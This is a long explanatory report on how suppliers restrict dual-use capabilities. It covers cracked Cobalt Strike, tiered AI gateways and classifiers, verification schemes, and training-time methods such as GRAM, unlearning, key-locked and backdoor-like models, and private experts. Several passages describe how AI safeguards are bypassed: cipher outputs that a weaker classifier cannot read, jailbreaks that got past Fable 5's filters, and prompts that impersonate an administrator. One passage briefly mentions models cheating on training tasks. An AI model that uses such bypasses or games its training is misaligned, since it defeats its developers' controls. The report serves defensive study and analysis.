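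Fortra vets prospective buyers, but attackers can get its software without buying it. Criminals have long used "cracked" copies, many of them older versions, that have been altered to run without a valid licence. Cybersecurity Dive reported that both criminals and government-backed hackers frequently used cracked copies to control computers they had broken into. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* linked the copies to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

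In 2023, Fortra began working with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that health organisations use to share information about threats, to find the copies and get them taken offline. During one week in June 2024, a larger police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers had disabled 593 of them by the end of the week.

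Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (March 2025) announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in circulation had fallen by 80% over two years. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* reported that Fortra and its partners had also shut down more than 200 malicious domains, and in the United States an unauthorised copy now typically stayed online for less than a week after they spotted it.

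This is a large improvement, although the 80% figure comes from the supplier and covers only the copies that investigators could see. Some attackers may have hidden their servers better or switched to other tools. The reduction took two years of work by a major technology company and the police of several countries, and about a fifth of the copies remained. Taking down a server does not erase the program, so a criminal who kept the files can start again on another machine.

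Vetting keeps Fortra from supplying attackers directly and gives investigators a list of legitimate customers. But it can't affect people who never ask Fortra for a licence.

### What suppliers can still control after delivery

| | Who the supplier checks | What the user gets | Can the supplier revoke access? | Who answers for misuse? | Known leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCNP | Each applicant, their employer and the intended use | Executable or source code; sometimes use of a hosted copy | It can end the licence, but a local copy still runs | The named licensee | Unclear; Iranian researchers cited the code in 2002 |
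| NASA software | Each requester, against the program's release category | Source code, an executable or both | Hardly, after transfer | The recipient who accepted the usage agreement | Researchers emailed software to an impostor; a distributor's employee sold it illegally |
| Technology under export control | Foreign nationals and overseas recipients | Technical data, source code or a look at either | An institution can close accounts but can't erase what people learned | The exporter and the people involved; an empowered official signs arms applications | Includes both NASA cases |
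| Cobalt Strike | Each buyer | A program to run on the buyer's machines | Not for cracked copies; takedowns disable only servers | The buyer for licensed use; often nobody identifiable for a cracked copy | Widespread use by criminals and state-backed hackers |

All four systems apply most of their controls before delivery. After that, the supplier depends on the recipient's honesty and the threat of prosecution. That threat has some effect on a university researcher who signed a licence in her own name, but very little on a ransomware gang in a country that won't extradite its members. A single dishonest or careless recipient can be enough for the software to spread, because every further copy can be made from the first.

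A supplier that hosts its software, like one that hosts an AI model, can log use and close accounts. None of these cases compares hosted and distributed versions of the same program, so the argument rests mainly on how the technology works. RSICC's cloud server at least shows that a supplier can host specialised, tightly regulated software.

If the software had been hosted, NASA could in both cases have closed the account once it discovered the problem, and looked up what the user had done. Hosting would not have prevented the mistakes themselves. Soong could have opened an account for Beihang University as easily as he sent it passcodes, and an impostor could have talked a NASA researcher into sharing a login. Hosting also has a drawback for honest customers, who must trust the supplier with their data. A red team may not want an outside company to hold a list of the security holes in a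 bank's network.

Most AI developers that sell access to their strongest models already host them, so they start with the control over users that Fortra spent years trying to regain. Even on a hosted service, records help only if someone other than the person who approves customers reads them. USRA had sales records throughout Soong's scheme, but he was exposed only when NASA started asking about the buyers.

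## How can one AI service give different users different capabilities?

A hosted service can give customers different capabilities while running the same model for all of them. Software around the model controls which requests the model answers and which answers reach the user, without changing the model's weights.

### What happens to a request

Suppose Brandt, a security tester, wants to check whether a client has properly repaired a software flaw. He asks an AI service to write an exploit, which is code that attacks the flaw. The gateway could handle his request in four steps:

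1. It authenticates Brandt through his login, or through a secret key that his employer's software sends with each request.
2. It looks up his access tier in the developer's records.
3. Classifiers label his request by topic or risk, and do the same for the answer as the model writes it.
4. The gateway compares the labels with his tier. It then delivers the answer, delivers it and logs it for review, sends the request to a weaker model, or refuses.

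The look-up can only use facts the developer has recorded. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Classification has to be fast because it happens while the user waits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September model, Claude Fable 5.1, describes a two-stage check for cybersecurity. A probe, a small detector that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. This second model uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. Most requests therefore skip the slower second check.

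When a request is flagged in Anthropic's own apps, it goes automatically to a weaker model, and the app shows which model answered. Companies that build on Claude through its programming interface get a refusal by default, with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", but can choose to have a weaker model answer instead. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal can also arrive partway through an answer. If a company has turned on automatic rerouting, later messages in a rerouted conversation usually go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, including those in biology, to discourage people from testing its filters on a large scale.

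Users need to know about such a switch, or they may mistake a weaker answer for the model's best. At its launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 limited some requests about developing rival AI models without telling users. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised and made the restriction visible, as Fortune (2026) reported.

Customers with confidential data may not want the developer to log their requests. Anthropic initially required all traffic on Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, to be stored for 30 days. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let eligible customers opt out of storage until it could offer a system that keeps the data under the customers' control.

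### Wybitul's framework

A gateway also needs rules about which content to restrict and for whom. Wybitul proposed a general scheme for this in 2025. Before launch, the developer and outside experts would sort sensitive content into categories and choose a verification requirement for each. The paper gives these examples for pathogen biology:

| Risk level | Example content | Verification required |
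|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None listed |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | Identity check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

Existing biosafety rules mostly classify whole organisms, which is too coarse for deciding what each user can access. Wybitul would divide work on a dangerous pathogen into parts, such as obtaining, growing and purifying it, and using specialised equipment. Experts would then judge how often each part serves harmless or harmful ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, because its schedules list the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But Wybitul concedes that, for some harmful projects, every part may be knowledge that legitimate researchers also need.

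For moderate-risk content, a developer could use a commercial identity service, which Wybitul estimates would have a one-time cost of under $2 per user. The check would mainly deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. High-risk content would require an existing certificate, such as a government permit to handle dangerous pathogens. But a scientist who designs vaccines entirely on a computer may never have needed a laboratory permit, and some countries don't issue an equivalent. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people in these situations.

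While the model writes an answer, the system would classify the output and check whether the user has access to that category. Its next step would depend on the risk and the classifier's confidence. If the classifier is confident that the content is restricted, the system would refuse and tell the user which verification would unlock the answer. In a borderline case, it could let the model finish, log the exchange in more detail, and review the answer before releasing it. Users who repeatedly break the rules could face tighter limits.

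How much verification inconveniences legitimate users depends on where the developer adds the checks. If the service requires verification only for requests it already refuses, users lose nothing and some gain access. This need not reduce safety, provided the checks are strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. Requiring verification for questions that the service now answers freely would make decomposition attacks harder, but it would also inconvenience legitimate users.

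Wybitul estimated that a deliberately crude system, which demands verification for every query about pathogens, would affect about 0.85% of queries. He used a dataset of one million anonymised conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude, which Anthropic had grouped by topic. He added up the shares of all topics whose names contained word fragments such as "virus", "genom" or "immune", and excluded names with fragments such as "agric" to remove false matches. For comparison, he cites an earlier Anthropic filter, Constitutional Classifiers, which wrongly refused about 0.5% of queries.

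The 0.85% figure is better read as a rough estimate than as the upper bound Wybitul calls it. The data count conversations instead of individual queries and leave out business customers. Fragments such as "neuro" match many conversations unrelated to pathogens, while a question about a virus under an unrelated topic name goes uncounted. The two percentages also measure different burdens, since a user can complete a verification once but can do little about a wrongful refusal. Most importantly, the average hides that the burden would fall almost entirely on people who work in or study biology.

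Wybitul describes the paper as "only a high-level proposal". It contains no experiments, so it can't show whether classifiers would reliably sort real answers into these categories.

### One model with two settings

Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement on 9 June 2026, when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two models have the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone could use Fable 5, but Mythos 5 was initially limited to vetted organisations that defend critical software.

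Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival). At launch, flagged requests went to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers flagged the tasks and Opus 4.8 handled them.

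Anthropic can lift the safeguards for one field at a time. It gave its cybersecurity partners Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and planned a version for biologists that would drop the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The company could therefore give each group different capabilities without training another model.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

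- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it. Anthropic blocks this on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to "known good actors".
- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Fable 5 allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
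- **Benign use**, such as debugging or installing security updates. The classifiers are not meant to block it, though they sometimes do.

Brandt's exploit belongs in the second category, so he would need a different tier. Since 6 October 2026, Anthropic has offered three tiers to verified security professionals. However, according to *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, they cannot get the block on prohibited uses of those models lifted through the ordinary application.

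Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and calls this a "safety margin". In biology, the margin was at first so wide that Fable 5 rerouted almost every question to a weaker model. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced biology rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still rerouted. Fable 5's launch supports the worry about Wybitul's average, since a block that affected only a small share of sessions kept professional biologists from using the model for their main work.

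### Permissive variants and separate models

Loosening the classifiers may not be enough for a specialist, because developers also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests. On 14 April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned (trained further) to be more permissive. It refuses legitimate security work less often and has some added abilities, such as analysing compiled software without its source code. OpenAI reserved it for customers in its highest access tiers. Other approved customers use the ordinary models with fewer interruptions from safeguards.

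The next month, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared three levels of access on two sample requests. The first request was for a working exploit for a published flaw. The default GPT-5.5 blocked the request or offered defensive help instead, while the same model with trusted access wrote the exploit. The second request was to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but the permissive variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built the attack and tried it on a local test system. OpenAI chose these examples, so they illustrate the intended boundaries but don't measure how consistently the models follow them.

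OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. It trained GPT-5.4-Cyber both to be more permissive and to gain new skills.

Separate models with different knowledge usually cost too much, but Wybitul considers them highly resistant to attack, because no prompt can extract knowledge that a model never acquired. Anthropic gets part of this benefit cheaply by rerouting flagged requests to an older model that already exists. The older model is weaker in general, so users whose harmless requests are flagged get worse answers.

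| | One model, adjustable safeguards | Permissive variant | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What differs between tiers | The filters around the model | How readily the model refuses, and sometimes its skills | What each model knows |
| What a new tier requires | New settings and tests | Further training and tests | Another full model |
| What remains if an ordinary user gets past the filter | Any refusals trained into the shared model | The general model's stricter trained refusals | The restricted knowledge is absent |
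| Example | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Fable 5's rerouting to Opus 4.8, in part |

Sharing one set of weights has a less obvious drawback. If Anthropic trained the model to refuse exploit development, it would refuse Mythos 5's approved users too. The shared model has to answer the requests of its most trusted users, so Anthropic relies more on classifiers to block those requests from everyone else. OpenAI can train its general model to refuse more because specialists have their own variant.

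### How well the filters hold

The main objection to these filters is that the model still has the capability. Anyone who gets past the filter can use it, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filter. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that a determined, well-resourced state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights.

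The filter may also be less capable than the model it checks, because developers often use small classifiers to avoid delays. Wybitul warns that attackers can exploit this gap. An attacker might ask for the answer in a cipher that the main model can write but the classifier can't read. Anthropic's probe may narrow the gap because it reads the main model's internal activity, though the final decision still involves a separate classifier.

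Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic offered outside researchers rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, which gave some reason for confidence, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

Then Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of this within three days of the launch, which led to its order of 12 June. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, even much weaker ones could produce the same exploit code, so the filter's failure apparently did not expose the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

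Developers can update filters without retraining the main model, perhaps within hours, but the published repairs took longer. Anthropic announced a new classifier on 30 June, 18 days after the government's order. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The biology update took several weeks. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

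Blunt measures, such as blocking a wider range of requests or suspending the model, are the most plausible way to respond within hours. A more precise classifier takes longer to train and test.

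## Can access limits be trained into the model itself?

Gateway filters are meant to keep unauthorized users from reaching a model's restricted capabilities, but they leave those capabilities intact. A developer can also train the model so that the version serving ordinary users lacks the restricted knowledge or can't use it, which means that someone who gets past the filter gains much less.

### One filtered model for each profile

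The most direct method is data filtering, in which the developer removes documents about a restricted field before training. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), most leading developers already do some basic filtering for safety. *DETER* (2026) cites an experiment in which the effect of filtering out material on biological threats lasted through extensive fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge.

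The drawback is the cost of training a separate model for each profile. Training spreads the influence of each document across the whole model, so the developer can't simply remove a field afterwards. With four restricted fields, each of which a user may or may not have access to, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles, which need 16 training runs.

Filtering also depends on finding the right documents in an enormous collection, usually with classifiers that need little compute but make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biology filter that caught 98% of the hazardous material, but only 44% of what it removed was hazardous, and it discarded more than 8% of the training data. Filters can also remove single tokens (words or fragments of words) instead of whole documents, and *DETER* reports that this gives a better balance between what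 the model loses and what it keeps.

Unlearning is a cheaper alternative. The developer trains one model on everything, then adjusts its weights to suppress its knowledge of a field. But the suppressed knowledge tends to come back quickly. Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from small models trained on Wikipedia, then measured how much biology text each one needed to match a model that had never lost that knowledge. A model treated with RMU, a well-known unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens, while filtered models needed 85 million to 92 million.

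Their own method also needed 92 million. It trains the model to store its knowledge of biology in a dedicated set of parameters, which the developer then deletes. The aim was to remove that knowledge for everyone, but a developer can instead switch those parameters off for one user and leave them on for another.

### How GRAM separates knowledge

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* turns this idea into a form of access control called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block of artificial neurons that transforms the numbers representing the text. GRAM keeps this block as a "core" for general knowledge and places a small auxiliary module beside it for each restricted field. The output of the layer is the sum of whichever parts are switched on:

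```
h_out = m1·E1(h_in) + m2·E2(h_in) + ... + mN·EN(h_in)
```

Here *h_in* is the layer's input, *E1* is the core block, and *E2* to *EN* are the auxiliary modules. Each *m* is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off, so *m1* is always 1 because the core is always on. If module 2 holds virology and module 3 holds cybersecurity, the vaccine researcher Haddad gets *E1* + *E2*, the security tester Brandt gets *E1* + *E3*, and an anonymous visitor gets *E1* alone.

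This works only if virology ends up in the virology module. A model learns by predicting text and correcting its parameters after each batch of examples, and the correction for each parameter is called its gradient. GRAM uses the label on each batch to decide which parameters to correct:

- **On a core batch**, such as general web text, the core is on. Sometimes a randomly chosen module is on too. Training updates every part that is on.
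- **On an auxiliary batch**, such as virology papers, the core and the virology module are both on. Training always updates the module, but updates the core and the other shared parameters only some of the time.

The developer controls this with three settings, or hyperparameters:

| Setting | What it controls | Risk of setting it too high |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread | The chance that an auxiliary batch also updates the shared parameters | Restricted knowledge leaks into the core |
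| Core robustness | The chance that a core batch runs with a random module on | The core comes to rely on the modules |
| Auxiliary factor | How often training draws on each restricted field | Less training time for general data |

After training, the service can change a user's profile by changing a few ones and zeros. It can also set a module's *m* to a value between 0 and 1. When the researchers did this, performance in the restricted field rose smoothly as *m* increased, while general performance stayed the same.

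Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, GRAM's profiles share one set of weights, but an ordinary user's requests never pass through the restricted modules.

### Measuring how much a model has lost

To test GRAM, the researchers needed to measure how much a model knows about a field. They began with loss, which is high when a model predicts real text badly. Loss is hard to interpret because it falls quickly early in training and very slowly later, so a small difference can represent a lot of learning.

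They therefore compared each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data. The compute ratio is the fraction of its training that the baseline had needed to reach the same loss. To calculate it, the researchers fitted a curve to the baseline's progress:

```
loss after s steps = A · (s + s0)^(−α)
```

*A*, *s0* and *α* are constants that differ by field. Suppose that for virology *s0* is 0 and *α* is 0.1, and the baseline finishes its 10,000 steps with a loss of 2.00. A model with its virology module off has a loss of 2.10. The baseline reached that loss after 10,000 × (2.00 / 2.10)¹⁰, or about 6,140 steps, so the compute ratio is 0.61. In this example, a loss only 5% higher is equivalent to missing almost 40% of the training.

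The ratio should be about 1 for a field that the user may access and ideally 0 for a withheld field. No method comes near 0, because a model that has never read a virology paper can still predict much of one from its knowledge of grammar and general science. A ratio of 0.61 doesn't mean that the model can answer 61% of virology questions. The measure is good for comparing methods, but it can't show whether a model is safe to give to a stranger.

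### What the experiments found

The researchers began with 26-million-parameter models and two million machine-written children's stories on 48 topics, four of which they treated as restricted. They also fine-tuned each model on a few stories about the restricted topics to see how easily it could recover that knowledge.

| Compute ratio | General stories | Allowed topics | Withheld topics | Withheld topics after fine-tuning |
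|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Unlearning (a method called MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column, while fine-tuning undid nearly all of the unlearning. The difference also shows in the stories. In one opening, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound. With the "alien encounters" module on, GRAM continued with a small glowing alien in the yard, and with it off, Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields.

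In these small models, the researchers also found that a developer can't get the best results on both allowed and withheld topics. Raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio for allowed topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but the ratio for withheld topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89. The researchers recommend a spread between 0.3 and 0.5.

The researchers then trained 800-million-parameter models on web pages, computer code and scientific papers. The four restricted fields were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Together these fields made up only 1% of the data. GRAM again roughly matched filtering, both in the fields it kept and in those it withheld.

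GRAM produced all five profiles in the test with one training run, whereas filtering needed a separate run for each. One profile had general knowledge only, and the other four each added a single field. The saving in training could be larger in practice because modules can be combined. Performance in virology held up when the researchers switched on all four modules together, which suggests that one run could supply all 16 possible combinations of the four modules.

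They then tried to recover each withheld field by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from it. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning. But the test represents an attacker with little data. It used less than a hundredth of the text Shilov and colleagues needed to fully restore capability in biology. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* predicts that an attacker with more data would recover some of the capability even from a filtered model.

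The results also held across seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, both filtering and GRAM left them further behind the baseline in the withheld fields, while general performance stayed close to it. This is encouraging, because a method that weakened with size would be useless for the models that matter most. However, the evidence is weakest for the largest models. The researchers trained the two largest sizes only once each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was out of line with the others, which they attribute to a change in how they combined training batches.

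When the researchers hid half of the labels for 400-million-parameter models, the ratio for withheld fields was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering has to treat unlabelled documents as general data, so the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. GRAM switches on every module for an unlabelled batch and updates the whole model.

The likely explanation is an effect called absorption. Once the labelled papers have made one module good at virology, the model relies mostly on that module for any virology text, so most of what it learns from unlabelled virology papers is stored there too. This could matter a great deal in practice, since no developer has perfect labels. But the researchers reported this test only with all the modules off. It shows that GRAM can keep virology from strangers when labels are missing, but it doesn't show that Haddad would still get a good virology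 model.

### What GRAM leaves unsolved

Some knowledge serves both permitted and restricted purposes, and no method can cleanly separate capabilities that overlap this much. GRAM is also only as precise as its labels. A single virology module gives Haddad the whole field, including parts she doesn't need, which falls short of least privilege. Narrower modules may help. On the children's stories, GRAM still worked with 20 restricted topics, though it withheld them slightly less well.

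All of these experiments stop after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then train models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and nobody knows whether this further training would strengthen or weaken the separation. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since used a related technique at this later stage, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their goal was to stop models from cheating on their training tasks rather than to control access.

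*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* acknowledges that GRAM would make training more complex, which large developers may prefer to avoid. They would also have to choose the restricted fields before training starts.

### Capability-gated models

A developer that already has a trained model needs a different approach. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) adapt an existing model once so that they can later weaken selected parts of it for each user.

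Their method builds on *No More, No Less* (2026), which showed how to give a model adjustable levels of privilege. Models do much of their work by multiplying numbers by large grids of weights called matrices. The method rewrites a matrix *W* as approximately the product of two others, *B* and *A*. At level *r*, the model uses only the first *r* columns of *B* and the first *r* rows of *A*, so lowering *r* removes part of what the model can compute. Vanagas and colleagues gave 84 matrices in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, ten levels each. A profile specifies a level for each of the 84 matrices.

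Profiles have a useful structure, known in mathematics as a lattice. Any two have a "meet", which takes the lower setting of each dial, and a "join", which takes the higher one. Imagine a model with only three dials, where turning down dial 1 suppresses biology and turning down dial 3 suppresses cybersecurity:

| | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haddad, barred from cybersecurity | 10 | 10 | 3 |
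| Brandt, barred from biology | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Meet: one user under both restrictions | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Join: Haddad and Brandt sharing answers | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The meet describes a student who is barred from both fields. The join describes what Haddad and Brandt could reach together, because each can ask the model questions that the other's profile handles badly. Here the join is the full model, so the two can get around both restrictions by cooperating. A developer should therefore check usefulness at the meet, where a user has the least access, and security at the join, where a group has the most.

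To find profiles that suppress one field and spare the rest, Vanagas and colleagues searched through many dial settings and scored them on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They had set aside half of the questions beforehand and used them only for the final results. This precaution changed the picture considerably:

| Field suppressed | Fall in accuracy, questions used in the search | Fall in accuracy, held-out questions | Full model's lead over guessing, held-out questions |
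|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 40.1 points |
| Chemistry | 16.0 points | 5.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 points | −1.0 points | 16.6 points |

A search through many candidates tends to pick some that do well by chance on the questions it uses, so part of the apparent effect disappears on new questions. On the held-out questions, the biology profile removed less than a tenth of the model's advantage over guessing, and the cybersecurity profile made the model slightly better at the subject it was supposed to suppress. These profiles are too weak to reliably withhold dangerous knowledge.

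The findings about combining profiles are more useful. On the held-out questions, adding a second or third restriction generally kept or deepened the suppression from the first. Biology accuracy fell by 3.8 points under the biology profile alone and by 6.1 points under all three together. A mathematical proof supports this pattern, but it assumes that turning down a dial never makes the model more accurate. That assumption is sometimes false, since accuracy improved in 383 of 2,016 measurements with a single dial turned down. Even so, no combination lost a significant amount of suppression on the held-out questions.

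However, restrictions that each leave a model useful can make it useless when combined. Suppose the model favours the right answer to a history question by a margin of 5, and restrictions A and B each reduce that margin by 3. With either one alone, the margin is 2 and the model still answers correctly. With both, it is −1 and the model answers incorrectly. If every question works this way, testing each restriction separately will show no loss of accuracy, but a model with both will get every question wrong.

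Vanagas and colleagues saw a similar effect in a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B. No single restriction changed its score in unrelated subjects such as philosophy and history by more than 1.6 points, but all three together reduced it by 17.1 points. Developers who use this method have to test every combination of restrictions they plan to offer.

### Secret keys and swappable adapters

Some researchers have tried teaching the model to recognise a password. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama models to answer medical questions only if the system prompt (the instructions placed before a user's message) contains a secret key of ten random tokens. This is the same technique as planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, except that the model's owner plants it. The models almost always refused medical questions without the key, and with it they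 answered about as well as models fine-tuned without a lock.

The models also refused when the researchers tried 30 wrong keys. That test is easy to pass because nobody is likely to guess ten random tokens. The knowledge is still in the weights, and the test doesn't show whether a jailbreak could extract it without a key. All authorised users share one fixed key, so if one of them leaks it, the developer can't revoke only that person's access.

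*Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) gave separate keys to three roles, for general use, coding and mathematics. The system scrambles the model's internal numbers just before they become words, and only the right key unscrambles them. The correct key unlocked at least 91% of the prompts for its role, while a wrong key unlocked at most 10%. The lock slowed the models by about 40%, and most of the answer-quality tests used only 20 examples. In live use, the software returns a "blocked" message before the model generates anything, so the protection depends on the server much as an ordinary gateway filter does.

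Adapters are a more practical way to package restricted knowledge. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains on top of a frozen model and can attach or detach. Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, used them to protect personal data in models trained on company emails and legal records. A request with a valid key goes to an adapter that reveals names and addresses, while any other request goes to one that hides them. A stolen key works until the owner revokes it, but the owner can replace it without retraining the model or the adapters. The method doesn't try to stop authorised employees from misusing the data.

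Adapters can also do much the same job as GRAM. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tested a model trained only on general data, with one adapter added for each restricted field. When the labels were complete, this worked about as well as GRAM for the same amount of training. It did worse when several adapters were on at once, and it had the same trouble as filtering when half of the labels were missing. A developer with good labels and only a few profiles might still prefer adapters because they are simpler. Adapters also let the developer add a field later, if it kept that field out of the original training data.

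### Private experts

The most carefully audited of these methods appears in *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026). Some large models contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them to process each token. Huang and Singh froze two such models and added private experts, which they trained to use software tools. The server checks the user's authorisation before the router chooses. In the modified layers, an authorised request can reach only the private experts, and any other request can reach only the original ones. If the authorisation is missing or garbled, the server treats the request as unauthorised, as the principle of fail-safe defaults requires.

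They attacked the system in 64 scenarios, for example by imitating an administrator in the prompt or mixing authorised and unauthorised requests in one batch. None of the 96 requests that the system should have denied reached a private expert. For comparison, they put an adapter behind a similar switch, and parts of it still ran 1,225 times when it was supposed to be off. This was only 0.04% of its normal activity, but it shows that developers should check what actually runs instead of trusting the switch.

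The access control worked every time, but the benefit of the private experts was less consistent. On one test of tool use, the larger model's success rate rose from 50.7% to 72.0% with the private experts. On a set of 160 harder problems that the researchers had kept sealed until the end, it was 15.0% without them and 14.4% with them, effectively no difference.

The guarantee also covers only the skills that the private experts learned. The method suits a company that wants to reserve a new skill for certain customers, but it can't remove any skill the original model already has. If that model can already write exploits, adding a locked set of experts won't stop anyone from using it to write them.

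### What each method guarantees, and against whom

How much protection a method gives depends mostly on what the attacker can access. An ordinary user of a hosted service can only send prompts. Some attackers can also fine-tune the restricted version, for instance if the developer sells fine-tuning or has published that version with the restricted parts deleted. A thief might steal the whole model, including the parts meant for specialists.

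| Method | Attacker who can only send prompts | Attacker who can fine-tune the restricted version | Thief with the complete system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | Finds little specialist knowledge | Recovers it slowly | Has the specialists' models |
| GRAM, or adapters on a filtered core | Finds about as little as with filtering | Recovered about as little as with filtering in small tests | Switches everything on |
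| Unlearning | Finds the field suppressed | Recovers it quickly | Has the original model, if the developer kept it |
| Capability-gated profiles | Finds the field slightly weakened | Meets no reliable barrier | Turns every dial up |
| Secret keys | Gets refusals, but jailbreaks are largely untested | Works on a model that still has the knowledge | Can remove the lock |
| Private experts | Can't run the added skill, but can use everything in the original model | Untested | Has the private experts |

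For a hosted service, filtering and GRAM offer the strongest protection against the most common attacker, because no prompt can switch on a part of the model that the server has left off. GRAM costs less than filtering for a developer with many profiles, but the largest model it was tested on had 5 billion parameters and no instruction training. The design is promising, but until someone tries it on a commercial model, developers can't depend on it and will still need filters at the gateway.

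None of these methods protects against the threat in the last column, so a developer that uses them must guard the complete weights as closely as before. They also don't stop someone from using a stolen login or an approved user from passing answers to someone else.

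## What do identity checks establish, and where do they fail?

When a developer says it has verified Brandt, the security tester, it could mean that a person called Brandt exists, that the account is his, that he works for a security firm, or that his purpose is legitimate. Each of these claims needs its own evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Passport and live selfie | A real person with this name took part in the check | Who uses the account afterwards |
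| Hardware security key | Whoever logs in has the device registered to the account | Whether the owner lent it to someone |
| Company email address or registry entry | The applicant can read mail at the company, or the company legally exists | Whether the company approved the application or is a front |
| Professional certificate | The holder once passed an exam or obtained a permit | Where the holder works now and what they intend |
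| Client's letter of authorisation | The client agreed to a particular test | Whether the letter is genuine and the tester will keep to it |

Only the letter is direct evidence of the user's purpose, and it covers a single job. A developer could phone the client to confirm it, but that takes staff time for every test. Registry checks cost little but are easy to pass. Beihang University bought NASA's aeronautics software through a small company that might well have passed one.

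### NIST's levels of assurance

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) is the usual standard for the first claim. It is the identity-proofing volume of NIST's SP 800-63-4, which US federal agencies follow and anyone else may adopt. The provider must check that Brandt's driving licence is genuine and accurate, distinguish him from everyone else it serves, and confirm that the licence is his, for example by comparing his face with the photo.

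The guidelines define three identity assurance levels (IALs), each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What happens | Main threats it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | The provider checks the applicant's details against reliable records, remotely or in person | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities, stolen personal details |
| IAL2 | The applicant supplies more evidence and passes a stricter test of ownership, remotely or in person | Targeted attacks, simple forgeries, stolen documents |
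| IAL3 | The applicant attends an on-site session with a trained agent and gives a biometric, such as a facial image | Advanced forgeries, and people who later deny having enrolled |

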